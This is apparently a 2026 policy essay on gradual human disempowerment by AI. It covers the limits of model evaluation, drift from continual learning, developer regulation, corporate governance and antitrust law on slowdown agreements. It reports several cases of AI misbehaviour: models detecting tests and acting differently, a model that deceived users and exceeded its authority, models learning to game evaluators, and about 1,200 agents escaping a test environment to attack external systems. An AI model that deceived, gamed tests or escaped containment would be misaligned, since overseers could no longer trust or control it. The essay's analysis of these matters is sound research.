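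One reply to Jedlička is that resistance weakens as labour loses bargaining power. The writers could stop production because the studios still needed them. If a retailer's AI system settles 80% of claims, a strike by the refund staff delays only the other 20%. People a firm never hired cannot strike against it, and slower hiring seems to be the main way AI is reducing jobs so far. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that automated security forces could put down a revolt, though Jedlička criticizes them for barely discussing this assumption.

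Some workers show early signs of losing bargaining power. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those that used AI most, with no detectable loss of jobs. The lowest earners were hit hardest and top earners showed no significant effect, so the professionals Jedlička relies on may have little reason to protest yet. *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* (UA.News) reports that workers who lost jobs highly exposed to AI took about a month longer to find new ones than other laid-off workers did. Goldman Sachs had to guess which layoffs involved AI because the survey it used had no question about this.

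The Luddites don't clearly support either side. They did organize, as Jedlička says, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. But his argument doesn't depend on the protesters winning. He thinks the prospect of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, a "social singularity", perhaps between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. Disempowerment might then be neither gradual nor peaceful. The outcome would also depend heavily on whether firms and governments still needed most people's work when the conflict came.

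## What testing models can show, and what regulating developers adds

Workers can resist being replaced only while firms still need them, so an early warning that firms are ceasing to need them would be valuable. Model evaluations, on which much of AI safety policy relies, can't provide that warning. They test what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government institute receives a model from the developer, tests it and reports on its abilities and risks. The report stays useful as long as users get the model that the institute tested.

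Even then, the result holds only for the model and scaffold (the software built around the model) as they were when tested. Performance depends partly on the scaffold, so anyone testing a model before release has to guess what scaffold each firm will build, and firms can change their scaffolds at any time.

### One test result, two different economies

Suppose many equally large retailers can rent the same frozen model, which is honest and accurate, does what each retailer wants, and passes every test. At first, 10% of the retailers use it to settle 80% of their refund claims, so people still decide 92% of all claims (1 − 0.1 × 0.8). If adoption spreads as quickly as in the earlier example of imitation, about 90% of the retailers use it after ten years, and people decide only 28% of claims (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Tests of the model would give the same result at the start and at the end, as at the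 call centre.

The change came from how many retailers used the model, which depended on how quickly they followed their rivals. If those retailers had automated only half of their claims, people would still decide 55% of all claims. An evaluator with only the model can't observe any of this or find out whether the former refund clerks have other work.

Tests of ability suggest how far automation could go. If no model can assess damage to a parcel, a retailer that automates all its claims handling will make more mistakes. But good test results may also speed up adoption, because retailers will trust an honest and accurate model with more of their claims.

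### What tests can still catch

If the risk lies in misaligned AI, the outcome depends on behaviour that evaluators can test. Greenblatt expects owners to keep control by asking their AI systems whether a plan would take it away, which works only if the systems answer honestly and competently. An evaluator could write a reorganization plan with a hidden flaw, such as a step after which the board can no longer replace the AI system, and check whether the model points it out. The evaluator could repeat the test with a chief executive who obviously wants to hear that the plan is fine. Other tests can show whether a model deceives its user or exceeds its authority, the faults that reportedly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

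Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. A model may recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in the vending machine simulation, and behave differently in real use. Tests can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears in 0.076% of conversations, a test of 1,000 typical conversations has a 47% chance of containing no example of it.

That rate comes from *Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic researchers and two people who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rated whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations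 a day would have 76,000 with this risk. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships, at about 8%, than in those about software, at less than 1%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

Users gave a thumbs-up to these troubling conversations more often than to the average conversation. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. These findings give some support to Davidson's story in which customers choose flattery over truth, and to Christiano's doubt that commercial pressure produces safe alignment.

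However, the study measures something different from gradual disempowerment. Under its definition, a clerk who loses a job to AI is not disempowered if they understand what happened and respond in line with their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either; the researchers give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The call centre's staff could therefore forget how to judge a damaged parcel without affecting the study's figures. The researchers acknowledge that Kulveit and colleagues describe a more permanent and structural loss.

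### Tests that go out of date

If models kept learning after deployment, the results of even a thorough test would soon be out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. These updates could cause problems even if nobody attacked CodeBot. Security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons might teach it how to exploit them. It might also refuse fewer dangerous requests, because many users who object to a refusal have an honest purpose and are happier when it complies. It might even learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer those more carefully than others.

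The effects of safety training have no special protection, because they are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A firm can delete a harmful note from a frozen model's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

One proposed remedy is a drift bound, which requires a new test once a model has changed by more than a set amount from the version evaluators last tested. The change is measured from that version, not from the previous update, because small changes add up. If 100 updates each lower the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points, no single update looks important, but together they lower it by 10 points. Regulators could also test the model continuously, but it might then learn from the tests how to pass them. Another idea is to check inside the model after each update that the parts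 responsible for refusals are still there, but the tools for this aren't yet mature.

Wilf-Townsend adds that there could be at least as many versions of a model as users. A pharmaceutical company might unintentionally teach its copy something that would help someone build a biological weapon, and an audit of the original wouldn't reveal it. Control would also shift from developers, who know how to look for such problems, to users, most of whom don't. Some specialized products are already updated frequently, such as a model that the coding company Cursor updates several times a day.

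### Testing whole organizations

In the experiments with simulated firms, teams of agents missed dangers that a single agent running the same model would have dealt with. An evaluator could therefore test a firm's agents as a team, along with the people who supervise them and the procedures they follow.

At the refund centre, the evaluator could test whether people still use their authority by slipping in 50 claims that the AI system has decided wrongly and counting how many the clerk corrects. If the clerk corrects only 5, the true correction rate is probably between 4% and 21%, so human review isn't achieving much even though a person approves every refund. The evaluator could also switch the AI system off for a day to see whether people could take the work back.

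Such tests would be expensive, because every firm is different and keeps changing. They make most sense at institutions whose decisions affect many people, such as banks, hospitals and tax offices. Each test also covers only one organization, so even if one retailer's clerks correct every planted error, we don't learn how many other retailers have dismissed their clerks.

Governments need statistics about the whole economy to track how much influence people have over it. Kulveit and colleagues propose counting the major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but the result would depend heavily on how statisticians weighted the decisions. Suppose an AI system settles 900 claims worth $20 each, and people settle 100 claims worth $500 each. The system makes 90% of the decisions but controls only 26% of the money ($18,000 of $68,000). A simple count also can't distinguish a clerk who decides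 from one who approves whatever the system recommends, so an index of human influence would also need results from tests of whether clerks catch planted errors. Labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages are easier to measure. They track how much firms and governments depend on people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more than deliberate control.

Developers could supply some of the data. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for evaluation to continue after release and for developers to publish the results. The Claude study suggests that a developer can do this on a large scale while protecting users' privacy. A similar study of business customers might show which decisions firms are handing over to AI, although firms would probably object to revealing how they work.

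### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law about powerful AI models has to define which models it covers. Many proposals use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and an amendment later added a minimum cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1, which did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

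*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this example to argue that the law should cover large developers as companies. A compute limit can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. The EU set its limit in 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. A law that applied to models with known dangerous traits would give developers a reason not to look for those traits.

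Under entity-based regulation, the rules depend on what kind of company a developer is. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing AI with broad, human-like abilities in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can check spending more easily than they can define a dangerous model, and the threshold would spare start-ups.

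Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, which can make a safe financial product risky overnight by managing it badly. A drug manufacturer can rarely do the same to a drug that has left the factory. Similarly to a bank, a developer might create risk by letting spies steal a technical secret, employing a saboteur, or combining two models that are harmless separately. Tests of a single model would miss all of these. They conclude that safety often depends mainly on the systems and processes around a model. This is close to the view that the risk lies in firms, although Ball and Ramakrishnan worry mainly about dangers such as deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

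They describe a range of possible duties without endorsing particular ones. At a minimum, developers might have to disclose their riskiest activities. Developers might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or accept constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. If developers regularly reported any dangerous new abilities they had found, regulators wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. That would help with continual learning, but Wilf-Townsend warns that rules about a developer's conduct could become much less effective if the important changes happened after the model reached customers.

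One objection is that a developer could split $1.6 billion of spending between two subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few leading developers. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit that they don't have a very good answer for the smaller ones.

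Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of rules on how businesses use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They think it might have covered a company just for advertising a job on social media. They see slower adoption as a drawback, whereas someone who fears gradual disempowerment might see it as a benefit. But paperwork about job advertisements would slow adoption without preserving much human influence.

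### Amodei's outline

In the essay announcing Anthropic's training delay, Amodei also proposed five principles for a US law on leading developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives most of the details.

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
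2. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait might start at 60 to 90 days, and an authority could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.
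5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains.

The second principle relies on model evaluations and has the same limits. The third and fourth matter more to the dispute about firms because they concern how a company organizes its work. Evaluators inside a developer could see whether staff still check the AI systems' work, and the waiting period would slow the replacement of people in AI research.

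Amodei's reason for wanting a law resembles the problem of the conscientious retailer. One careless developer can endanger the public even if most are careful. But he also thinks competition can raise standards. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he accepts that commercial competition can also lower standards.

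Anthropic has started following parts of the outline voluntarily. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, have had nearly the same access as employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at the leading developers don't get everything an employee would, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that risk reports and tests will have much effect, since a developer can meet the wording of a requirement while ignoring its purpose.

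Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collects further criticism. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could give dangerous work official endorsement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models.

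Some states, including California, New York and Illinois, already have laws for leading developers. ARI points out that none of these laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. President Trump would probably veto a stronger federal law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

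### Models that never leave the developer

Developers can use a model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If an unreleased model helps to design its successor, people could lose influence over AI research before any outside body has tested the model.

It isn't clear whether the EU's AI Act covers this. The Act applies to a developer that puts an AI system into service, including for the developer's own use in the EU. But it applies to a general-purpose model only once the developer places the model on the market, and a model that stays inside the company doesn't seem to be on the market.

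Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, thinks the gap may be smaller than it looks. A developer that wants a model to do research has to give it tools and other software, which makes it part of a system. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the same passage exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

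The Act also exempts models and systems that developers create and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests interpreting this exemption using EU chemicals law, which separates small laboratory experiments from product development. On that reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps build the next commercial product would not. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, however, thinks internal research models generally fall outside the Act. California's SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Amodei's outline also covers internal use explicitly.

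### The firms outside these rules

These rules apply to companies that build AI. A retailer that rents a model doesn't spend $1 billion a year developing one, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger wouldn't cover it. Their proposal also leaves out specialized systems that process insurance claims, a job much like settling refunds. Amodei's waiting period would stop a developer from using a new model to improve its successors, but a retailer could use the model to replace refund clerks the day it went on sale.

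Slower releases would give employees and governments more time to adjust, but firms could still automate a great deal with the models they already have. A government could go further and require developers to build a human approval step into their products. A retailer that found the approval step too slow could download an open model and run it without one.

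## Corporate governance and competition law

If the risk lies in firms, the people who direct them seem well placed to reduce it. For example, if a retailer's board wanted a person to approve refunds, the retailer would keep one without a law requiring it. Company law determines who directs a firm and whom they have to serve.

In most large companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Under Delaware law, which governs most big American companies, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but not to employees or customers. British directors have to consider employees and the community, but their aim must be the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders.

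These duties leave directors considerable freedom. American courts rarely overrule a decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A board could keep people handling unclear refund claims because it expects customers to value that, even if the decision later lost money. A conscientious retailer that gives up its refund staff is therefore more likely to be responding to its customers' choices than to its directors' legal duties, and changing those duties would not bring the customers back.

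### How AI advice could weaken a board

Directors also need to know what their company is doing, and they learn much of it from the chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive who can ask an AI system for advice instead of the board. The paper is purely theoretical, so its results depend on its assumptions.

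The chief executive looks for a deal, such as an acquisition, and then finds out whether they can judge it themselves. If they can't, they can ask the board, which usually gives good advice. But asking suggests that the executive is not very able, and a tough board will then replace them. Shareholders choose the executive's bonus for a successful deal and how independent the board is, which sets the chance that it will be tough.

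In Ferreira and Li's numerical example, a successful deal is worth 1 to the company, keeping the job is worth 0.048 to the executive, and a deal that goes to the board succeeds 60% of the time. By the model's formulas, shareholders do best with a bonus of 0.04 and a board that is tough half the time. An executive who asks for help gains 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 in expected bonus and risks 0.5 × 0.048 = 0.024 in expected job value, so asking is just worthwhile, but the executive would keep quiet if the board were any tougher.

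If an AI system can solve 20% of the problems the executive can't, keeping quiet and using it brings an expected bonus of 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, with no risk of dismissal. Asking the board adds only 0.016, which no longer makes up for the 0.024 at risk, so the executive stops asking. To hear about difficult deals again, the shareholders have to make the board friendlier. A safer job also lets them pay a smaller bonus, but that gives the executive less reason to ask, so the board has to be friendlier still.

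The table gives the best arrangement for shareholders in four cases, each adding to the one before. The first three use Ferreira and Li's numbers, and the last applies their formula to an invented improvement in the board's advice.

| | Bonus | Chance that the board is tough |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.040 | 50% |
| AI solves 20% of the problems that defeat the executive | 0.033 | 28% |
| AI also increases the executive's own skill by half | 0.027 | 23% |
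| AI also raises the board's success rate from 60% to 80% | 0.027 | 34% |

In the second case, the company keeps more bad executives and is worth less. The executive gains nothing, because lower pay cancels out the extra job security. Shareholders weaken the board merely because the executive could use AI instead. The executive then goes back to asking the board for help, so an observer might see no AI in use.

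An AI system that improves the executive's skill also weakens the board, but it makes the company more valuable because more deals succeed. When directors have AI too, their advice improves and executives have more reason to ask for it, which repairs part of the loss. If directors used AI to find out what the executive knew, nothing would change in the model, because the executive already tells them. Reversing the whole loss would require AI to help directors much more than executives. Ferreira, writing for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, thinks this is unlikely because chief executives use AI daily while most independent directors work part-time.

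Real shareholders may have less room to adjust than those in the model, because American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A formally independent director can still be friendly, though. A test of the model would have to separate executives' use of AI from AI's other effects on a company, such as making its staff more productive.

For gradual disempowerment, the most important assumption is that the board gives better advice than the AI system. If that stopped being true, an executive who couldn't judge a deal would have no reason to ask the board. The directors would keep their authority but lose the information they need to use it. In Critch's story, boards give up their check-ins to save time, whereas here they could lose them because the chief executive no longer needs their help. The model also counts only what shareholders and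 executives gain or lose, so even a perfect repair would do nothing for an employee such as a refund clerk.

### Seats for workers and duties to the public

German law reserves seats for employees on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a reform that ended this requirement for smaller stock corporations formed after August 1994. Those formed earlier still had to give workers a third of the seats, so the economists could compare companies formed just before and just after the change.

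The companies with worker directors had more capital, such as machinery and buildings, and more of it per worker. They outsourced less work, did not pay noticeably better, and were about as profitable. This is good evidence against the fear that powerful workers scare off investment. It gives less reason to hope that worker directors would hold back automation, since their companies used more equipment per employee. But most equipment of that period needed someone to operate it, and worker directors might vote differently on a system that replaced their colleagues. Even then, they would have only a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them.

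German law also ties workers' board seats to the number of employees. A company formed today has to give workers a third of the seats if it has more than 500 employees, and half if it has more than 2,000. A retailer that used automation to cut its staff from 2,500 to 400 would lose its worker directors. Legislators could avoid this by tying the seats to revenue instead, although it isn't obvious who should elect the worker directors of a company with very few employees.

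Another approach is to change directors' duties. In Delaware, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, is a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's commercial arm became one in 2025, under a nonprofit foundation.

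This form does more to let directors balance profit against other interests than to let anyone else hold them to that balance. Only shareholders can sue over it, so a clerk who loses a job to one of Anthropic's models can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In 2023, Anthropic described a further safeguard, a trust that would come to elect most of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees would also have to find out what the company was doing, a difficulty that Ferreira and Li's directors face too.

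OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* argues that nobody should expect goodwill from a listed company that has to show its shareholders growth and owes more than $100 billion for computing and data centres. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by at least six weeks, announced within two weeks of the flotation, is modest evidence against this. But the directors of an ordinary company could probably have defended such a short delay as good business. A delay long enough for rivals to overtake Anthropic would be a far better test of how much its legal form affects its decisions.

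### More rivals, more pressure

Competition law can change the terms for a whole market, which no single board can do. Its usual purpose is to stop a few firms from gaining too much power, and some of its supporters want to apply it to AI soon. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Von Thun worries about personal AI agents, which buy things, send emails and make reservations for their users. People can switch between chatbots fairly easily, but it is much harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and has access to their bank, calendar and email.

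Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, thinks a few companies could end up standing between most buyers and sellers. They could charge high commissions, collect sensitive data and steer users without their noticing. He wants authorities to stop these companies from favouring their own agents, make switching easy, ban invasive surveillance, and require agents to act in their users' interests.

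His last proposal would make alignment with users a legal duty. Greenblatt's argument that people can keep control by asking AI systems for honest advice also depends on similar alignment. Competition may not produce it if customers prefer flattery, as in Davidson's second story.

Courts seem more willing to open markets to rivals than to break companies up. In September, a US judge rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its advertising exchange. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judge instead ordered Google to work with a rival open system, let publishers take their data elsewhere and stop favouring its own tools, under six years of supervision. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports that the European Commission is investigating how Google and WhatsApp build AI into their products.

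Opening a market can also increase the pressure to replace people. Suppose that keeping clerks to handle unclear claims adds 1% to a retailer's prices. A retailer with 80% of all customers might lose 2% of them over the higher prices, because the alternatives are inconvenient. If a court split it into four similar chains with shops on the same streets, a chain that kept its clerks might lose 20% of its customers. The break-up would spread power among more owners but make it harder for any of them to keep people in charge.

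Monopolies aren't necessarily safer, since software is cheaper than clerks for them too. The effect of competition also depends on which market gains competitors. Von Thun's proposals would give retailers and consumers more AI suppliers without creating any more retailers. Each retailer would depend less on one supplier, which limits concentration. But competing suppliers tend to offer cheaper and better systems, so all the retailers would probably automate sooner.

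### Agreements to slow down

Competing companies could ease the pressure by agreeing to slow down, but competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. The question became urgent for AI developers in 2026. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported the call the same day.

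Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* divides Amodei's proposal into three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination worldwide. The first step requires no agreement between competitors. In the second, companies might agree that a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate must pass specified safety tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need the government to mediate or waive antitrust law.

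Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

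In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) shows how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still holds back another's product. If they all sign a formal agreement, a court might find it illegal per se. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

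A safety justification might fail even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on people who are not customers. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider possible years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

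The European equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development, as a pause probably would. But an agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause joined by every leading developer might fail the last condition. Huijts thinks companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and don't obstruct new or growing competitors.

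One European case shows why authorities are suspicious. Carmakers had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. A pause is meant to make AI developers more careful, not less, but it would also involve engineers holding back improvements because their employers had promised one another to do so.

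The question is already before a US court. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that in late October the plaintiffs were still disputing whether SpaceXAI could take its part of the case to arbitration.

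Officials have offered the companies meetings rather than an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading developer with a concern could come and discuss it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a possible template, a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement for AI would cover a warning about a flaw in a model, but not obviously an agreement on release dates.

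In July, the department also relaunched a service that tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Within a month, it withdrew a letter it had issued under the same service in 1987, according to Lent and Schwartz's *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (2026). Such letters also don't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Even so, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred official guidance to a formal exemption. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

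### Safety measure or cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same objection about AI. Leading developers spend enormous sums on training because they fear rivals will overtake them. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less without losing their position. Rules that a large company can afford to follow might also ruin a start-up, and an agreement with China could restrain the makers of cheap open models, which compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

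The article compares Amodei's plan with one proposed in the 1930s by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted trade associations to keep prices high. Swope's plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees and influenced the National Recovery Administration, under which American companies formed cartels. Amodei wants developers to be able to verify one another's safety practices, which the article compares to railway cartels lobbying for laws that required railways to publish their rates, so that no member could secretly undercut the others.

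According to OhmyNews, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic's lobbyists of wanting the law to cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations. The leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the threshold would also cover much smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold of $1 billion a year would avoid this problem, which suggests that legislators can answer part of the cartel objection by choosing which companies a law covers.

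David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that safety agreements increase output rather than reduce it when they prevent a catastrophe. He also argues that the law protects such agreements as ancillary restraints, meaning limits on competition that a legitimate joint project needs. Suppose a pause reduces an industry's output by 10 units but lowers the chance of losing 1,000 units by 2 percentage points. The pause prevents an expected loss of 20 units, so customers benefit overall. If it lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of 5 units, and customers are worse off. A court would have to decide how much the pause lowers the risk, which nobody can measure.

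Lawyers on both sides of the dispute agree that the form of an agreement matters. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers would have done better to emphasize joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from joint safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. Joint research is safer in court but weaker, because any company can change its timetable when it becomes inconvenient.

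The danger may be real even if the companies would profit from a pause, and a profitable agreement is more likely to last. But the railway comparison identifies a real problem, since the checks that stop developers from cheating on a pause would work equally well for a cartel. An effective pause also has to bind newcomers, who would otherwise catch up while the others wait, and an established company would want a cartel to do the same.

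A law could separate the two purposes better than a private agreement. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's legislative outline takes this route. Legislators could still set the thresholds to suit large companies, but they would have to do so in public, and the companies would have no reason to meet privately to discuss how fast to work.

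### Concentration, race and drift

These tools address different forms of the risk. Power can end up with a few owners. Firms can race, each dropping human oversight because its rivals do. A firm can also drift, as its directors and staff gradually stop making decisions even though no rival forces them to. The table shows each tool's likely effect on each form.

| Tool | Concentration | Race | Drift |
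|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed boards | Little effect | Little effect, unless rivals follow | Helps |
| Worker seats | Gives people other than owners a say | Little effect | Helps while the firm has enough employees |
| Public benefit status | Little effect | Lets directors accept some losses | Helps if directors use their freedom |
| Opening markets to rivals | Helps | Can make it worse | Little effect |
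| Agreements to slow down | Can make it worse | Helps | Buys time |
| A legal duty on all competitors | Depends on whom it covers | Helps | Helps only if it covers how firms use AI |

The pacing dispute concerns companies that build AI, so it does not settle what the firms that use AI may agree to. Suppose the ten retailers promised one another that a person would decide every unclear refund claim. They would be limiting how they compete on cost, and a lawyer might defend the promise as a way to improve service. Arguing that the promise preserves people's influence over the economy would be a much weaker defence in an American court, which may refuse to count benefits unrelated to competition. However, US antitrust law exempts workers who organize, so a union could demand this commitment from all ten retailers even if they might not be allowed to make it to one another.

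## Labour law and duties on firms that deploy AI

A law can require all ten retailers to do something that competition law might stop them from agreeing to among themselves. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws that apply to deployers, the firms that use AI. The drafters mainly wanted to protect individuals from unfair decisions, so it isn't obvious that these laws would also slow a general loss of human influence.

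### The EU's rules for deployers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their purpose. In employment, these are systems that select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on people's behaviour, or monitor and evaluate their work. The category also includes systems used in credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of a firm that uses such a system. The firm must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the firm has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about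 them. People seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but not to consult them. The European Commission's *Recital 92* notes that older duties to consult workers still apply. For example, a 2002 directive requires consultation on decisions likely to substantially change how a firm organizes work. This could include a retailer's decision to automate its refund desk, even though a refund system isn't high-risk. The retailer would then have to seek an agreement with its workers' representatives, but could usually go ahead without one. Member states can also adopt rules more favourable to workers, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline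 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

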